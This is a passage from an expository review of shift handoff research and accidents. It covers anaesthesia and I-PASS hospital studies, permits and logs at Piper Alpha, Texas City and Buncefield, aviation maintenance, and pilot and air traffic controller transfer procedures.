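Schiavi, Mershon and colleagues (2023) set a more realistic task in *Measurement of Information Transfer During Simulated Sequential Complete Shift-to-Shift Intraoperative Handoffs*, a study at Johns Hopkins, a university hospital in Baltimore. The first anaesthetist in each of 32 chains studied the case of a complicated patient in the middle of spine surgery. The next day she answered unrelated questions for five minutes, as a distraction, and then handed the patient over to a second anaesthetist, who later did the same with a third, and so on for up to four handoffs. Senders in half the chains briefed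 from a sheet generated by the hospital's electronic record, while the rest used only their memory. After the handoff, each sender answered 25 questions about the patient without the sheet, for a maximum of 50 points.

The first anaesthetists in the chains averaged only 31 points, and scores fell by about four points with each handoff. The sheet raised scores by nearly seven points but did not measurably slow the decline. It seems to have worked largely as a reminder for the sender, because much of its benefit already appeared in the first anaesthetists, who had not received a handoff. They scored 35.5 with the sheet and 26.7 without it, presumably because reading from it had refreshed their memory of the case.

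The sheet also prevented the worst failures. No chain with the sheet had a score below 12, while 7 of the 16 chains without it had at least one, including a few scores of 1 or 2. Receivers asked an average of 12 questions when the sender had the sheet and 19 when the sender didn't. Without the sheet, each handoff was about two minutes shorter than the one before, probably because less information was left to pass on.

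An anaesthetist in a real operation could check the sheet or the record again, so less information would be lost than these scores indicate. Even so, the steady decline is a good reason not to rely on a spoken briefing when a patient will be handed over several times in a day.

### When the printed sheet is wrong

Unlike the simulated patients, real patients change, so a printed handoff sheet goes out of date. Rosenbluth, Jacolbia and colleagues estimated how fast this happens in *Half-life of a printed handoff document*. They reviewed all 1,563 orders that would have changed the drugs, diet, location or resuscitation status of 100 adults who were inpatients at a San Francisco hospital on one day in 2014. A sheet printed at six in the evening would have been out of date for half the patients by midnight. On the day shift, it would have been out of date for half of them after 3.3 hours. Sheets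 for surgical patients went out of date faster than those for medical patients.

"Half-life" is a loose comparison with radioactive decay. If the sheets decayed that way, with a half-life of six hours, three-quarters of the patients would have wrong details after a twelve-hour night. The actual figure was 59%, or about 12 patients in 20. The researchers also counted every order regardless of its importance, so a new prescription for a mild painkiller counted as much as an order to stop warfarin.

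Even so, some of these changes are dangerous. For example, a day nurse might print her sheet at noon, when warfarin is still due at six, and the doctor might stop the drug at four. A night nurse who relied on the sheet would think someone had missed the dose and might give it. He would be safer with no drug list, because he would have to open the chart.

About 90% of the orders concerned drugs, and the San Francisco researchers questioned whether drug lists belong on paper at all. The expert panel in *Variation in Printed Handoff Documents*, by Rosenbluth, Bale and colleagues, had listed drugs among the essential contents, though, preferably copied across by computer. Automatic copying prevents typing errors, but the list still starts to go out of date once it is printed. It makes sense to keep facts that change in a record that everyone updates, such as the chart or a shift log, and to use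 the sheet for the reasons, the worries and the plan for the night, which the chart often lacks.

The panel examined handoff sheets from nine children's services in the United States and Canada. Only 4 of 23 possible items appeared on every hospital's sheet: the patient's name, age, weight and drugs. Five hospitals had a space for contingency plans, and just one had a space for how ill the patient was.

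### The five parts of I-PASS

The researchers who collected those sheets were preparing to test I-PASS, now the best-known standard format for hospital handoffs. The name stands for its five parts, applied here to the woman on warfarin.

| Part | What it covers | For the woman on warfarin |
|---|---|---|
| **I**llness severity | Stable, unstable or a "watcher", who may get worse | Watcher |
| **P**atient summary | Why the patient is in hospital, what has happened and the plan | Her blood clots much too slowly, so the day nurse withheld the six o'clock dose |
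| **A**ction list | Jobs for the receiver | Look up the result at nine and ring the doctor |
| **S**ituation awareness and contingency plans | What could go wrong and what to do about it | If she bleeds, ring the doctor at once |
| **S**ynthesis by receiver | A read-back in the receiver's own words | The night nurse repeats the plan |

None of the five parts is an obvious place for a constraint. The ban on warfarin could go in the summary, the action list or the contingency plans, so a sender could also leave it out of all three. A sender who thinks of the action list as a list of tasks may easily omit a prohibition.

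I-PASS is also a training programme. In the main study, doctors attended a two-hour workshop, did an hour of role-play and had a computer module for self-study. Senior doctors watched them hand over and gave feedback. The hospitals changed their written templates to match the five parts and ran a campaign with posters and a logo.

Amy Starmer and colleagues introduced this programme on children's wards at nine hospitals in the United States and Canada. At each hospital, they counted errors for six months before the programme started and in the same six months of the following year. *Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program* (2014) reports that across 10,740 admissions, medical errors fell by 23%, from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions. Preventable adverse events, which are injuries caused by errors, fell by 30%, from 4.7 to 3.3 per 100 admissions. The spoken handoff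 took 2.5 minutes per patient, compared with 2.4 before.

Every hospital in the study adopted the programme, so nobody knows how much errors would have fallen without it. Hospitals often run several safety projects at once, and the American 16-hour limit on junior doctors' shifts took effect in 2011, during the study. The nurses who searched the records for errors knew whether the programme had started. Two doctors who did not know then classified each incident, but they could judge only the incidents the nurses had found.

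One result does suggest that the programme made a difference. The rate of non-preventable adverse events hardly changed, from 3.0 to 2.8 per 100 admissions. If the nurses had become less thorough, or the patients less ill, that rate should have fallen too.

The detailed results make it less clear how much the briefings helped. Medication errors made up about half of the total and did not fall significantly, although a forgotten drug instruction is a typical handoff failure. A large part of the improvement came from a miscellaneous category. Errors in taking a history or examining a patient fell from 43 to none, which seems too large a drop to credit to better briefings alone. Errors fell significantly at six of the nine hospitals. Excluding one of these, which had an unusually large drop, reduces the overall fall from 23% to about 17%.

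### Whether patients benefit

Later studies agree that I-PASS changes what people say and write. They disagree about whether it protects patients.

*Implementation of the I-PASS handoff program in diverse clinical environments* (Starmer, Spector and colleagues, 2023) reports the most favourable results. The researchers coached 32 hospitals, many of them treating adults, through the programme and asked residents each month how many of their patients had come to harm because of a poor handoff. Reported harms fell by 47%, from 17.5 to 9.3 minor harms and from 1.7 to 0.9 major harms per doctor per year.

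This is weaker evidence than the earlier count of errors. The residents judged for themselves whether a handoff had caused the harm, after months in a programme meant to improve handoffs. There was again no comparison group, and the hospitals had applied to take part. Several of the researchers also own shares in a company that trains hospitals in I-PASS. They disclosed this, and statisticians unconnected to the company did the analysis.

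Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues (2022), in *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention*, measured outcomes that do not depend on opinions of the handoff. They adapted the I-PASS format for two trauma centres in Boston, adding plans for antibiotics and for drugs that prevent blood clots. Eighteen months later, the written notes were better on eight of nine elements, but readmissions, blood clots, delirium and infections of the wound or urinary tract had not changed significantly.

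The programme could have prevented some harm without affecting these figures. The researchers compared about 1,000 patients before the change with about 1,000 after it, far fewer than in the nine-hospital study. Patients also return to hospital for many reasons unrelated to handoffs. Staff received their instructions by email, without the original workshop. The study is therefore weak evidence that I-PASS fails, but it does show that better notes don't prove patients are safer. Stenquist and colleagues also point out that they scored notes on whether each element was included, not whether it was accurate.

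The most rigorous test was a stepped-wedge trial in six children's intensive care units in Argentina, which adopted a Spanish version of the full programme in random order between 2018 and 2019. Units still waiting to start served as a comparison for those that had begun. Handoffs followed the format much more closely afterwards, but the rate of preventable adverse events was 60.4 per 1,000 days in hospital both before and after. The ratio between the two periods was 1.0, with a confidence interval of 0.74 to 1.34, which just excludes the 30% fall found on the North American wards.

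The earlier result could still be right. Intensive care staff watch their patients so closely that they may catch the consequences of a bad briefing before anyone comes to harm. Reviewers in Argentina also worked from medical records, which miss errors that nobody wrote down, and the units still waiting may have begun to improve early because they knew they would have to change. In a similar trial in eight adult intensive care units, fewer doctors said that a poor handoff had left them unprepared (7.2% against 10.2%), but patients stayed in intensive care and on ventilators for as long as before.

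A hospital that trains its staff in I-PASS can therefore expect fuller briefings that take little extra time. Injuries could plausibly fall on ordinary wards too, where staff check each patient less often, but probably by less than 30%. None of these studies shows which part of the programme matters most, because the hospitals introduced the format, the training and the supervision together. Read-back is sensible, but these studies provide no separate evidence for it.

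### For and against a standard format

The best argument for a standard format is that people forget things. In the 32-hospital study, spoken briefings usually or always had all five parts in 66% of observed handoff sessions, up from 20%. *Implementation of the I-PASS Handover Framework in an Internal Medicine Unit* also describes gains on each part at a Sudanese teaching hospital, despite supply shortages. A format also helps the receiver. If briefings normally end with a contingency plan, the night nurse will notice when one is missing and can ask for it.

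Emily Patterson, and separately Michael Cohen and Brian Hilligoss, have questioned how far hospitals should standardise handoffs. Their worry is that a fixed format can displace judgment and conversation. A sender who has to fill in the same headings for every patient may stop asking which patient she is most worried about, and a receiver who is waiting for the next heading may not interrupt with a question. (Fixed headings in the notes that AI agents write for each other carry a similar risk.)

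In the Boston programme, staff marked only 1.6% of patients as watchers, which Stenquist and colleagues thought was too low. Perhaps "stable" had become the default answer. *Improving Patient Handoffs and Transitions in Care Among Residents* reports failures in half of the 38 I-PASS sessions that chief residents observed at one hospital. A doctor passed on incorrect information in ten sessions, and the contingency plan was missing in twelve. Two-thirds of the residents were nonetheless confident in their handoffs.

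Doctors may also stop using a format they find too slow. Kapuria, Hanna and colleagues (2025), in *I-PASS-Based Handoff Pilot in a High-Volume Urban Hospital*, describe a pilot in Atlanta that used a written tool and chat messages but not the full training. In a survey, 79% of respondents were satisfied with handoffs during the pilot, yet doctors used the written tool only 45% of the time and dropped it when the project ended. In interviews, they complained about having to write an entry for every patient, even those who were doing well. One said that colleagues would fill it in on their first day of duty "and then they wouldn't update it", which leaves an outdated note that can mislead a night doctor.

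The Boston surgeons also kept using their version for 18 months without a workshop. The head of department gave reminders, anyone who skipped the template got a polite email, and the residents who had designed it changed it when colleagues complained. The difference between the two hospitals probably had more to do with how they managed the template than with its headings.

One compromise is to keep the same headings and let the length vary. Even the three senior doctors in Geneva left out severity for four of their eight patients and a contingency plan for three. A stable patient who is going home in the morning needs only a few words under each heading, but they are still useful. "Nothing to do tonight" shows the receiver that the sender has thought about it, while a blank could mean that she forgot. The nine-hospital study counted such a statement as a complete action list.

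Read-back is harder to shorten. Most of the emergency staff Heilman and colleagues consulted wanted to save it until the end, with a sentence or two for each patient, because repeating each plan in turn would take too long. But by then the receiver may have heard reports on a dozen patients, and one participant pointed out that it is easy to mix up the patients' plans. A department short of time could have the receiver read back the plans for watchers and unstable patients immediately after hearing each one, then briefly summarize the rest at the end.

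## Recording unfinished work so that the next shift can see it

A briefing covers only what the sender knows, and in a refinery or on an offshore platform the sender often doesn't know enough. Operators hand over to other operators, while the fitters who have taken part of the plant apart hand over to other fitters or go off duty until morning. An operator who wants to start a pump at night may not know that fitters have dismantled part of it, because the operator he relieved didn't know either. He needs a record of unfinished work that he can check before he touches the pump, and a padlock on the pump would also help.

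### Permits, isolation and logs

Plants that handle dangerous materials control maintenance with permits to work. A permit is a signed form in which the operators allow a team to do one job on one piece of equipment, with certain precautions. If the team stops halfway, its supervisor suspends the permit until work resumes. When the equipment is fit to run again, the supervisor returns the permit and an operator signs to accept the equipment back. Nobody may run the equipment until the operator has signed, even while the permit is suspended.

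Operators also isolate the equipment, cutting it off from anything that could move it or fill it, because a form can't stop a pump from starting. For a pump, they disconnect the electricity and close the valves on either side. Because anyone can reopen a valve, a careful operator locks it shut and tags it with the permit number. For dangerous fluids, fitters may also bolt a solid plate into the pipe, or close two valves in a row and open a small vent between them to divert any leak.

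The shift log is a running account of the shift, which the incoming operator reads on arrival. It should include things that no permit covers, such as an odd reading or an alarm that keeps sounding, and mention any permits that matter to the next shift.

### Two permits for one pump

The permits, the isolation and the log all failed on Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil and gas platform, on 6 July 1988. Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, held a public inquiry that sat for 180 days. The Center for Chemical Process Safety's *Piper Alpha Case History* (2005) condenses his report, and Macleod and Richardson's *Piper Alpha* (2018) adds detail about the plant's layout.

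The gas from Piper's wells contained condensate, a liquid that was mostly propane. Two pumps, A and B, could push it into the oil pipeline, and normally one ran while the other stood by. Each had a relief valve to let fluid out if the pressure got too high. Pump A's relief valve was on the floor above, about 8 metres higher than the pump and 15 metres away.

Maintenance staff had two jobs on pump A that day. One was a repair to the coupling between the pump and its motor, which they had not yet begun. The other was a test of the relief valve, which fitters had removed and taken to a workshop. Each job had its own permit, and neither permit listed the other. If each had included the other's number, an operator who took out the pump permit to return the pump to service would have seen that another job had to be closed first.

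The fitters covered the open pipework where the valve had been with a blind flange, a metal disc that bolts over the end of a pipe. Nobody tested the flange for leaks or locked the valves that isolated the pump. To bring pump A back into service, an operator only needed to restore the electricity, reconnect the air supply to those valves and open them from a panel beside the pump. A padlock tagged with the relief-valve permit number would have stopped him until he found out what the number meant.

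By the end of the day shift, the relief valve was ready to go back, but no crane was free to lift it. The day staff left the job until morning rather than pay for overtime. The supervisor suspended the permit and returned it to the control room without telling the operators what state the job was in. The company's procedure required maintenance and operations staff to inspect the site together before they signed. But the operators were busy with their own handoffs at that hour, and supervisors usually signed alone and left the form behind. A joint inspection would have shown an operator the blind flange if the two of them had climbed to the floor above, since it was hard to see from the pump.

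At the shift change, the outgoing operators told the incoming ones about the pump repair but not about the relief valve. Neither the control-room log nor the maintenance log mentioned the valve. A line in either log, such as "pump A relief valve off, blind flange fitted", would have been enough to inform them. Read-back would not have helped, since the outgoing operators probably didn't know about the valve. One member of staff told the inquiry, "It was a surprise when you found out some things which were going on."

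The incoming operators could still have asked to see every suspended permit, but lead operators did not review them at shift change. According to Macleod and Richardson, suspended permits were filed by trade in the safety office. An operator asking there about pump A would have had to guess which trades had been working on it.

At about 21:45, pump B stopped and would not restart. The platform needed a working pump to keep up production, and the night shift knew of only one obstacle to using pump A, a minor repair that nobody had started. Macleod and Richardson think it was reasonable for the shift to consider restarting pump A. The operator accepting the pump back had the last chance to find the missing valve, by following the pipework from end to end before letting in any condensate. Lloyd's Market Association (2025), a body that represents insurers, likewise concludes that only a check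 on the spot would have revealed that the valve was missing.

The explosion came at about 22:00.

The padlock depends less on memory or diligence than the other checks do. Cross-references work only if somebody reads them, and Piper's staff ignored their existing rule about joint inspections. Cullen's report describes the permit procedure as "knowingly and flagrantly disregarded". Operators can ignore a rule about padlocks too, but once a padlock is on, a person in a hurry has to bypass it deliberately.

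An accident that killed a contract rigger on the platform in September 1987 had already exposed faults in both the permits and the shift handoffs. The company pleaded guilty in a case over the death but made no substantial improvement to the system. The lead safety operator, who monitored the permits, reported no problems, and managers took this to mean that all was well.

### What witnesses saw and what the inquiry inferred

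Most of the wreckage was on the seabed, and none of the platform's senior managers survived, so the inquiry relied heavily on witnesses. The control-room operator survived and described the order of the alarms. Other witnesses had heard a sustained screech just before the explosion. Testimony also showed how staff handled permits and logs in practice.

No witness could establish the whole sequence of events from the restart to the leak. BTW Media, a news site that has summarised the inquiry's findings, reports that Cullen concluded on the balance of probabilities that condensate escaped from the blind flange after the night shift tried to restart pump A. As little as 30 kilograms over half a minute would have been enough. Macleod and Richardson also qualify their account, writing that the fitters "almost certainly" put a blind flange on the pipe and that the operators "are believed" to have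 taken steps to restart the pump.

The inquiry could completely rule out few of the other explanations, but many of them required several unlikely events in a row, and there was no evidence that any of those events had happened. The faults in the permits and the handoff are well documented, but their role in causing the explosion is an inference, though a strong one.

### Why so many people died

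The disaster killed 167 people: 165 of the 226 on board and two crew members of a rescue boat. A better handoff would probably have prevented the first explosion, but other faults turned a small leak into the deadliest accident in the history of offshore oil.

Piper was the hub of a network of platforms, and the Society of Petroleum Engineers' *Process Safety* attributes the scale of the disaster mainly to the gas in three high-pressure pipelines. The first of these burst about 20 minutes after the explosion. Two neighbouring platforms also kept pumping oil for 40 minutes to an hour, because the explosion had cut off communications and their managers expected someone to tell them if they needed to stop. Some of that oil flowed back to Piper through a shutdown valve that had apparently failed to close tightly, and burned beneath the gas pipelines. Macleod and Richardson think that stopping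 the oil sooner would probably have made a difference, but that nobody could have emptied the gas pipelines in time.

The platform's own fire pumps never started. Staff had switched them to manual so that divers would not be sucked into the inlets, and smoke and flames kept anyone from reaching them. Even if the pumps had started, the water might not have helped much, because a test in May had found about half the sprinkler heads blocked in the module where the fire was worst. The structural steel had no fireproofing.

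Evacuation failed as well. Smoke covered the helicopter deck within about a minute, and nobody managed to launch a lifeboat. The Center for Chemical Process Safety reports that 81 people died of smoke inhalation in the living quarters, where they had been trained to wait for instructions. Most survivors had found their own way down to the sea.

### A one-line log entry at Texas City

On Piper Alpha, the logs did not mention the valve. At BP's refinery in Texas City in 2005, the night shift wrote something down, but too little to be of much use. An explosion there on 23 March killed 15 workers. The CSB, the US board that investigates chemical accidents, traced it to a tower that operators had overfilled with flammable liquid while starting up part of the refinery.

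The night shift began the startup, then stopped and left the rest to the day shift. This was unusual, and the written procedure assumed a continuous startup. The night shift's lead operator filled the tower from a small control room near the equipment. He did not mark off the steps he had completed. He spoke briefly with his supervisor and the operator in the central control room, then left about an hour before his shift ended. The entry in the central log read, "ISOM: Brought in some raff to unit, to pack raff with."

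In the entry, "ISOM" was the unit, "raff" was short for raffinate, the liquid the unit was processing, and "pack" meant fill. The entry left out how much liquid had gone in, which equipment it had filled and which steps came next. The day operator took it to mean that only the tower contained liquid, but the pipes and heat exchangers were full too. The colleague who briefed him had not filled the tower and could add little, and the man who had filled it had already left. A supervisor with experience of the unit arrived more than an hour late and spoke to nobody from the night shift.

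The sparse entry gave the day operator only a vague picture of the plant, but a better entry might not have prevented the tower from overfilling. CSB calculated that the night shift had filled it to about 13 feet. By 13:04 the liquid had reached 158 feet, because the day shift had been pumping more in for three hours with the outlet valve closed. The operator had closed it after a hurried conversation by phone and radio about which storage tanks were full, and nobody wrote those instructions down. Meanwhile, a faulty gauge misled the day operator by showing the level falling to 7.9 feet, and a separate high-level alarm never sounded.

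The day operator would have learned more from a copy of the startup procedure with every completed step initialled than he did from the log. But the initials on this procedure were not reliable either. A supervisor had initialled the alarm checks as complete when technicians had tested only some of the alarms. The day operator could see that information was missing where there was a blank, but he could not recognise false initials without testing the equipment himself.

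A BP training document explained that each shift must understand what earlier shifts had done and what it was expected to do next, but the CSB found that the refinery had no policy to put this into practice. BP's own *Fatal Accident Investigation Report* adds that supervisors were away from the unit during the shift change and that it was unclear who was in charge of the startup.

### The wrong tank at Buncefield

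On 11 December 2005, a fuel tank overflowed at the Buncefield oil depot, north of London, and the vapour exploded. The outgoing and incoming supervisors there met, talked and used written logs, but their handoffs still had problems. John Wilkinson, who worked on the official investigation, describes these problems in *Pass it on! Revisiting shift handover after Buncefield* (Wilkinson and Lardner, 2013).

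Three pipelines delivered fuel to the depot, and the supervisors had to track which pipeline was filling which tank and how much room each tank had left. On the night of the accident, the control-room staff all had the same mistaken idea of which pipeline was feeding which tank.

The supervisors had largely designed the log sheets themselves, and the pipeline sheet had no proper space for the busiest pipeline. Managers had never decided what the sheets had to include. When short of time, supervisors passed information on by word of mouth, the method that loses details fastest over several handoffs. A handoff usually took about ten minutes, and nobody required the two supervisors to go through the tank and pipeline displays together. If they had traced each pipeline to its tank on the screen, they would have had a good chance of spotting the mix-up, although shift staff and managers had also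 not shared important information about the operation and maintenance of the tank gauges.

The rota at Buncefield made it harder to catch mistakes. With twelve-hour shifts, a supervisor may hand over to a colleague in the evening and take over from the same colleague in the morning. If he passes on a wrong idea, he may well get it back twelve hours later, apparently confirmed. Wilkinson found that mistaken ideas about the pipelines and tanks had lasted through several handoffs. A surgical patient may benefit when a new anaesthetist sees the case afresh, but the supervisors at Buncefield were less able to see the site that way. One of them had also worked on his own for only six weeks.

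Wilkinson adds that these supervisors were following the depot's normal practice. It seems unfair to blame the accident on a careless individual when any colleague would have handed over in much the same way.

### A half-finished job that looked finished

Continental Express Flight 2574 broke up over Texas on 11 September 1991, killing all 14 people on board. The night before, maintenance staff had removed a row of fasteners from the front edge of the left horizontal stabiliser, part of the aircraft's tail, and nobody put them back. According to *Passing the Baton*, by Parke, Hobbs and Kanki, the US National Transportation Safety Board found that staff might have detected the error if the two shifts had followed the airline's handoff procedures.

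The incoming shift was taking over a maintenance job from people who did the same work, unlike the operators on Piper Alpha. They could in principle have learned about the missing fasteners from the outgoing shift, the paperwork or the tail itself. But an aircraft with some fasteners missing can look much like one with all of them in place, so whoever removed them needed to record the removal in a separate entry as soon as it was done. If a mechanic plans to write up the whole job at the end and the shift ends first, there is no record of the steps that left the aircraft unsafe.

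### How often handoffs fail

These reports explain how a handoff went wrong. Like Cooper's interviews with anaesthetists, they can't show how often that happens, because nobody counted the uneventful handoffs. Supervisors at Buncefield presumably handed over in the same informal way on hundreds of nights when no tank overflowed. The reports also make a poor handoff look more dangerous than it usually is, since a gap in a log does no harm if a gauge works or a colleague notices the problem.

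In *Shift handover*, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, observes that most accidents from failed communication at shift changes involved planned maintenance. The same difficulty arises here, because maintenance may be especially hard to hand over or may simply be very common. To tell which, someone would have to count the maintenance jobs that were handed over safely.

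The rate of errors after a handoff is easier to estimate in air traffic control, because controllers hand over often and their employers record errors even when there is no accident. Parke and colleagues cite an American study in which a quarter of controllers' errors came in the first 15 minutes after a handoff. Wilkinson and Lardner mention British controllers who change over about every 90 minutes. If the American controllers did the same, those 15 minutes would make up a sixth of their working time, and errors would be about one and a half times as frequent then as on average. This is a rough estimate, and lost information may not be the whole explanation, because even a controller who has received a perfect briefing needs a few minutes to get used to the traffic.

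### What HSE recommends

In 1996, HSE published occupational psychologist Ronny Lardner's review of research on shift handoffs. HSE's guidance still refers readers to the review and divides a handoff into similar stages. The outgoing worker prepares, the two workers talk, and the incoming worker checks the information while taking over responsibility. The workers should talk face to face and also use written information, and both are responsible for getting the handoff right. Employers should work out what incoming staff need to know, design the logs around those needs with the people who will use them, and allow enough time for handoffs.

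HSE also advises employers to plan maintenance so that, if possible, a team can finish it within one shift. Finishing the work in one shift would have avoided the suspended permit on Piper Alpha, though it would have required some overtime and might have left the fitters tired.

Wilkinson and Lardner say that handoffs need more care after a long absence, between experienced and inexperienced staff, and while the plant is behaving abnormally, maintenance is unfinished or a safety system is out of action. At least the last two conditions applied on Piper Alpha, where maintenance was unfinished and the fire pumps were on manual.

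The reasoning behind this list comes from *Safe Communication at Shift Handover* (Adamson, Lardner and Miller, 1995). Each worker has a mental model of the plant, an idea of what is running, what is broken and what will happen next. If the outgoing and incoming workers have worked the same shifts all week, their models are nearly the same, and a short one-way report may be enough. If the incoming worker has had ten days off, or the plant is in the middle of a startup, the models differ, and the incoming worker has to ask questions and repeat things back to find the differences. This would explain why the Texas City handoff needed far more than one line, though a brief entry might have been fine on an ordinary morning with the unit running steadily.

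There is little direct evidence for the advice. Adamson and colleagues watched 15 handoffs at BP's Grangemouth refinery in Scotland and compared them with a list of good practices, such as preparing beforehand, talking through the log and summarising at the end. The handoffs lasted between one and eleven minutes, and none included everything on the list. Most operators wrote their logs in plain ruled diaries, which recorded what had happened on the shift but little about what should happen next.

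The refinery then introduced structured logs for about 55 jobs. Every log had headings for safety, maintenance and technical problems, outstanding work and comments, with a space for signatures, and the operators in each job helped choose the other headings. The heading for outstanding work is probably the most valuable, because a diary-style log encourages people to record what they have done rather than what is left to do. Honeywell's *Effective Shift Handover* also argues for such forms because an organisation drawing one up has to decide in advance which items must be included, which nobody had done at Buncefield.

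About three months later, 71% of 38 staff said the logs had improved, and 66% said the handoffs had. People who had helped run the project collected these opinions, and there was no comparison group. The refinery had no known incidents caused by a poor handoff before the project, so the project had none to reduce. The same company owned Texas City, and CSB notes that managers there apparently learned nothing from the work at Grangemouth.

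### Notes, conversation and the work itself

Parke and colleagues ran an experiment to test the advice to combine talking with writing. Fifty people took turns repairing sets of bolts, each fitted with a series of numbered nuts and washers. Every participant had ten minutes to find worn parts and look up replacements, then five minutes to hand over to the next person. The researchers designed the task so nobody could finish a repair in one turn. At the end, they counted how many of the eight bolts in each room had mistakes.

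| How participants handed over | Bolts with mistakes, out of 8 |
|---|---|
| Written notes only | 6.2 |
| No message, only the layout of the workbench | 4.8 |
| Notes and an audio recording | 4.0 |
| Notes and a video recording | 3.6 |
| Notes and a face-to-face talk | 3.5 |

Handoffs that used only notes led to the most mistakes, even though those notes were about 50% longer than the others. Adding a conversation cut the mistakes by nearly half. Recordings worked almost as well, although receivers couldn't ask them questions, so the benefit may have come more from hearing or seeing an explanation than from asking about it. Alternatively, participants may not have made full use of the conversation. Senders asked an average of only one question per handoff, so they could rarely have found out whether the receiver had understood.

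Most surprisingly, people who were given only the workbench and no message made fewer mistakes than people who received notes, although the difference could be due to chance. Perhaps they looked more carefully at the bolts because they had nothing else to go on. They may also have made fewer mistakes because they got less done, since the researchers counted mistakes only on bolts that somebody had worked on. Either way, the experiment does not support the idea that a longer note can replace looking at the work. The study was small and the task took ten minutes, and a bench with eight bolts is much easier to inspect than an oil platform where the missing part is on another floor.

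Wilkinson and Lardner argue that industry needs to apply the existing guidance more than it needs new research. The accidents mostly support this view. Piper Alpha had a rule about joint inspections, Flight 2574 had handoff procedures and Texas City had a sensible training document. The Energy Institute, a professional body, describes an HSE study of 16 offshore companies in which some had not defined responsibilities at a handoff, and some did little or nothing to check how staff handed over in practice. Still, research on which parts of the guidance prevent accidents would be useful, because a busy crew is unlikely to follow all of it. Lardner's original fieldwork dates from 1992, and much of the later guidance for hospitals, aircraft maintenance and even a Mars rover mission draws on it.

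Offshore crews still have the same kind of accident. In April 2023, gas leaked and a worker was injured during work on a closed-off pipe connection on Statfjord B, a platform in the Norwegian North Sea. *Investigation of an incident with personal injury and gas leak*, by Norway's offshore safety regulator, Havtil, lists several underlying causes, including the handoff, the isolation plan and the check that the system was no longer under pressure.

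## Settling who is responsible from now on

A handoff can leave nobody responsible for a task, even with a full briefing and a good log. Suppose the day nurse tells the night nurse that the clotting result is due at nine. She means that he should look it up. He takes it as background, because on his last ward the laboratory rang the doctor directly. At nine nobody looks, although both know about the test. Reading back the facts might not expose the problem, because the nurses agree on them.

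The sender and receiver may disagree, without knowing it, about who is responsible for a task after a handoff. If the sender thinks the task has passed to the receiver and the receiver thinks it hasn't, nobody does it. If each thinks the task is theirs, both do it, which is harmless for a phone call but dangerous for a dose of warfarin. When several people are present, each may assume that someone else is watching.

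### Nobody watching the altitude

On the night of 29 December 1972, Eastern Air Lines Flight 401 was approaching Miami when the green light that confirms the nose wheel is down and locked failed to come on. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Aircraft Accident Report* (1973) reconstructs the next eight minutes from the aircraft's recorders.

The crew climbed to 2,000 feet and flew west over the Everglades while they dealt with the light. The captain told the first officer, who was flying, to engage the autopilot. The first officer then took the light apart and jammed it when he tried to put it back. The captain helped him and sent the second officer below the floor to look at the wheel mechanism. A maintenance specialist who was travelling in the cockpit later went down to help.

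Meanwhile, the aircraft began to sink. The captain may have pushed the control wheel as he turned to speak to the second officer, which would have switched off the autopilot's altitude hold. One or both pilots later reduced engine power, probably to control the speed. A half-second chime sounded when the aircraft strayed 250 feet from its altitude, but nobody mentioned it. Seven seconds before impact, the first officer said, "We did something to the altitude." Investigators found no fault in the aircraft except two burnt-out bulbs. The crash killed 101 people, two of whom died more than a week later.

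The captain commanded the flight, and the airline trained its crews to have one pilot monitoring the aircraft at all times. But when the first officer turned to the light, nobody took over the monitoring from him. The NTSB wrote that "positive delegation of aircraft control was not accomplished."

A clear delegation might not have saved the flight. The investigators listed the lack of one among several steps towards the accident, but named the crew's failure to monitor the instruments as the probable cause. Pilots also told them that crews relied on autopilots more than the designers had expected, so a pilot assigned to watch the instruments might have become less attentive too. Still, he would have had more than two minutes to notice the descent, and a chime to alert him to it.

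A controller in Miami also had a chance to prevent the crash. His radar display showed the plane at 900 feet, but he knew the display could be wrong for a few sweeps, so he asked, "how are things comin' along out there?" The crew answered that they would like to turn back, which reassured him. They crashed 28 seconds later. He could have asked the crew to confirm their altitude just as quickly. Warning aircraft about the ground was not part of his job, but the investigators thought that anyone in the system who sees an apparent danger should speak up.

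### Three steps between pilots

Pilots have a short routine for passing control to each other. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Positive Exchange of Flight Controls Program* (1995) recommends it to all pilots, especially instructors and students, because doubt about who was flying had led to numerous accidents. The instructor says, "You have the flight controls." The student immediately answers, "I have the flight controls," and the instructor repeats, "You have the flight controls." They should also check by eye that the student has hold of the controls. To return control, the student follows the same steps and keeps flying until the instructor says, "I have the flight controls."

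After the second step, the instructor knows that the student has accepted, but the student can't be sure that the instructor heard. The repetition in the third step confirms that the instructor did. The instructor can't be sure that the student heard the repetition, but this hardly matters, because by then the student is flying and the instructor can see it.

*Assuming Control Of The Aircraft*, a US Navy training manual from Navy Flight Manuals, requires pilots to say "controls" when handing over the aircraft and rules out vague words such as "it", presumably because "you've got it" could also refer to the radio. *Change of Controls*, a Swiss training page from SPHAIR, adds that the pilot who is flying keeps hold of the controls until the other pilot has taken them and confirmed it, so if the second pilot is distracted and doesn't answer, the first is still in control.

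Some pilots find it hard to let go of the controls. In *You have the flight controls*, from the American pilots' association AOPA, a flight examiner recalls a candidate whose hands and feet kept creeping back to the controls during the examiner's demonstration. The examiner advises making sure both pilots know who is *not* supposed to be in control. On Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009, both pilots sometimes moved their controls at the same time.

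The FAA calls the exchange a proven procedure but gives no figures. The case for it rests mainly on the accidents and on common sense, and it takes almost no time or effort.

### How air traffic controllers change places

Unlike a pilot, who can take the controls in a second, a controller taking over busy airspace first has to learn where the aircraft are and what the outgoing controller has planned for them. The FAA's *Standard Operating Practice (SOP) for the Transfer of Position Responsibility* (2014) therefore calls for a briefing before the transfer and a check after it.

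| Stage | Incoming controller | Outgoing controller |
|---|---|---|
| Preview | Follows a checklist, reads the status displays, watches the traffic, listens to the radio, then says that the briefing may begin | Keeps controlling the traffic |
| Verbal briefing | Asks whatever is necessary to understand the situation | Explains anything abnormal, the traffic and which aircraft are in radio contact, and answers every question completely |
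| Assumption of responsibility | States or otherwise indicates that he or she has taken responsibility | Releases the position and makes a mental note of the time |
| Review | Checks and updates the information, and checks the equipment | Goes through the checklist and notes again, points out omissions, watches to see whether the newcomer needs help, then signs the newcomer on and signs off |

The incoming controller must settle any open questions before accepting the position. Both controllers are equally responsible for the briefing, so the incoming controller can't later complain that it lacked detail if he accepted it without asking questions. The FAA's *Administration of Facilities* allows only one certified controller at a time to be signed on and responsible for a position. The outgoing controller logs the time of the change, and the facility records the briefing if it can.

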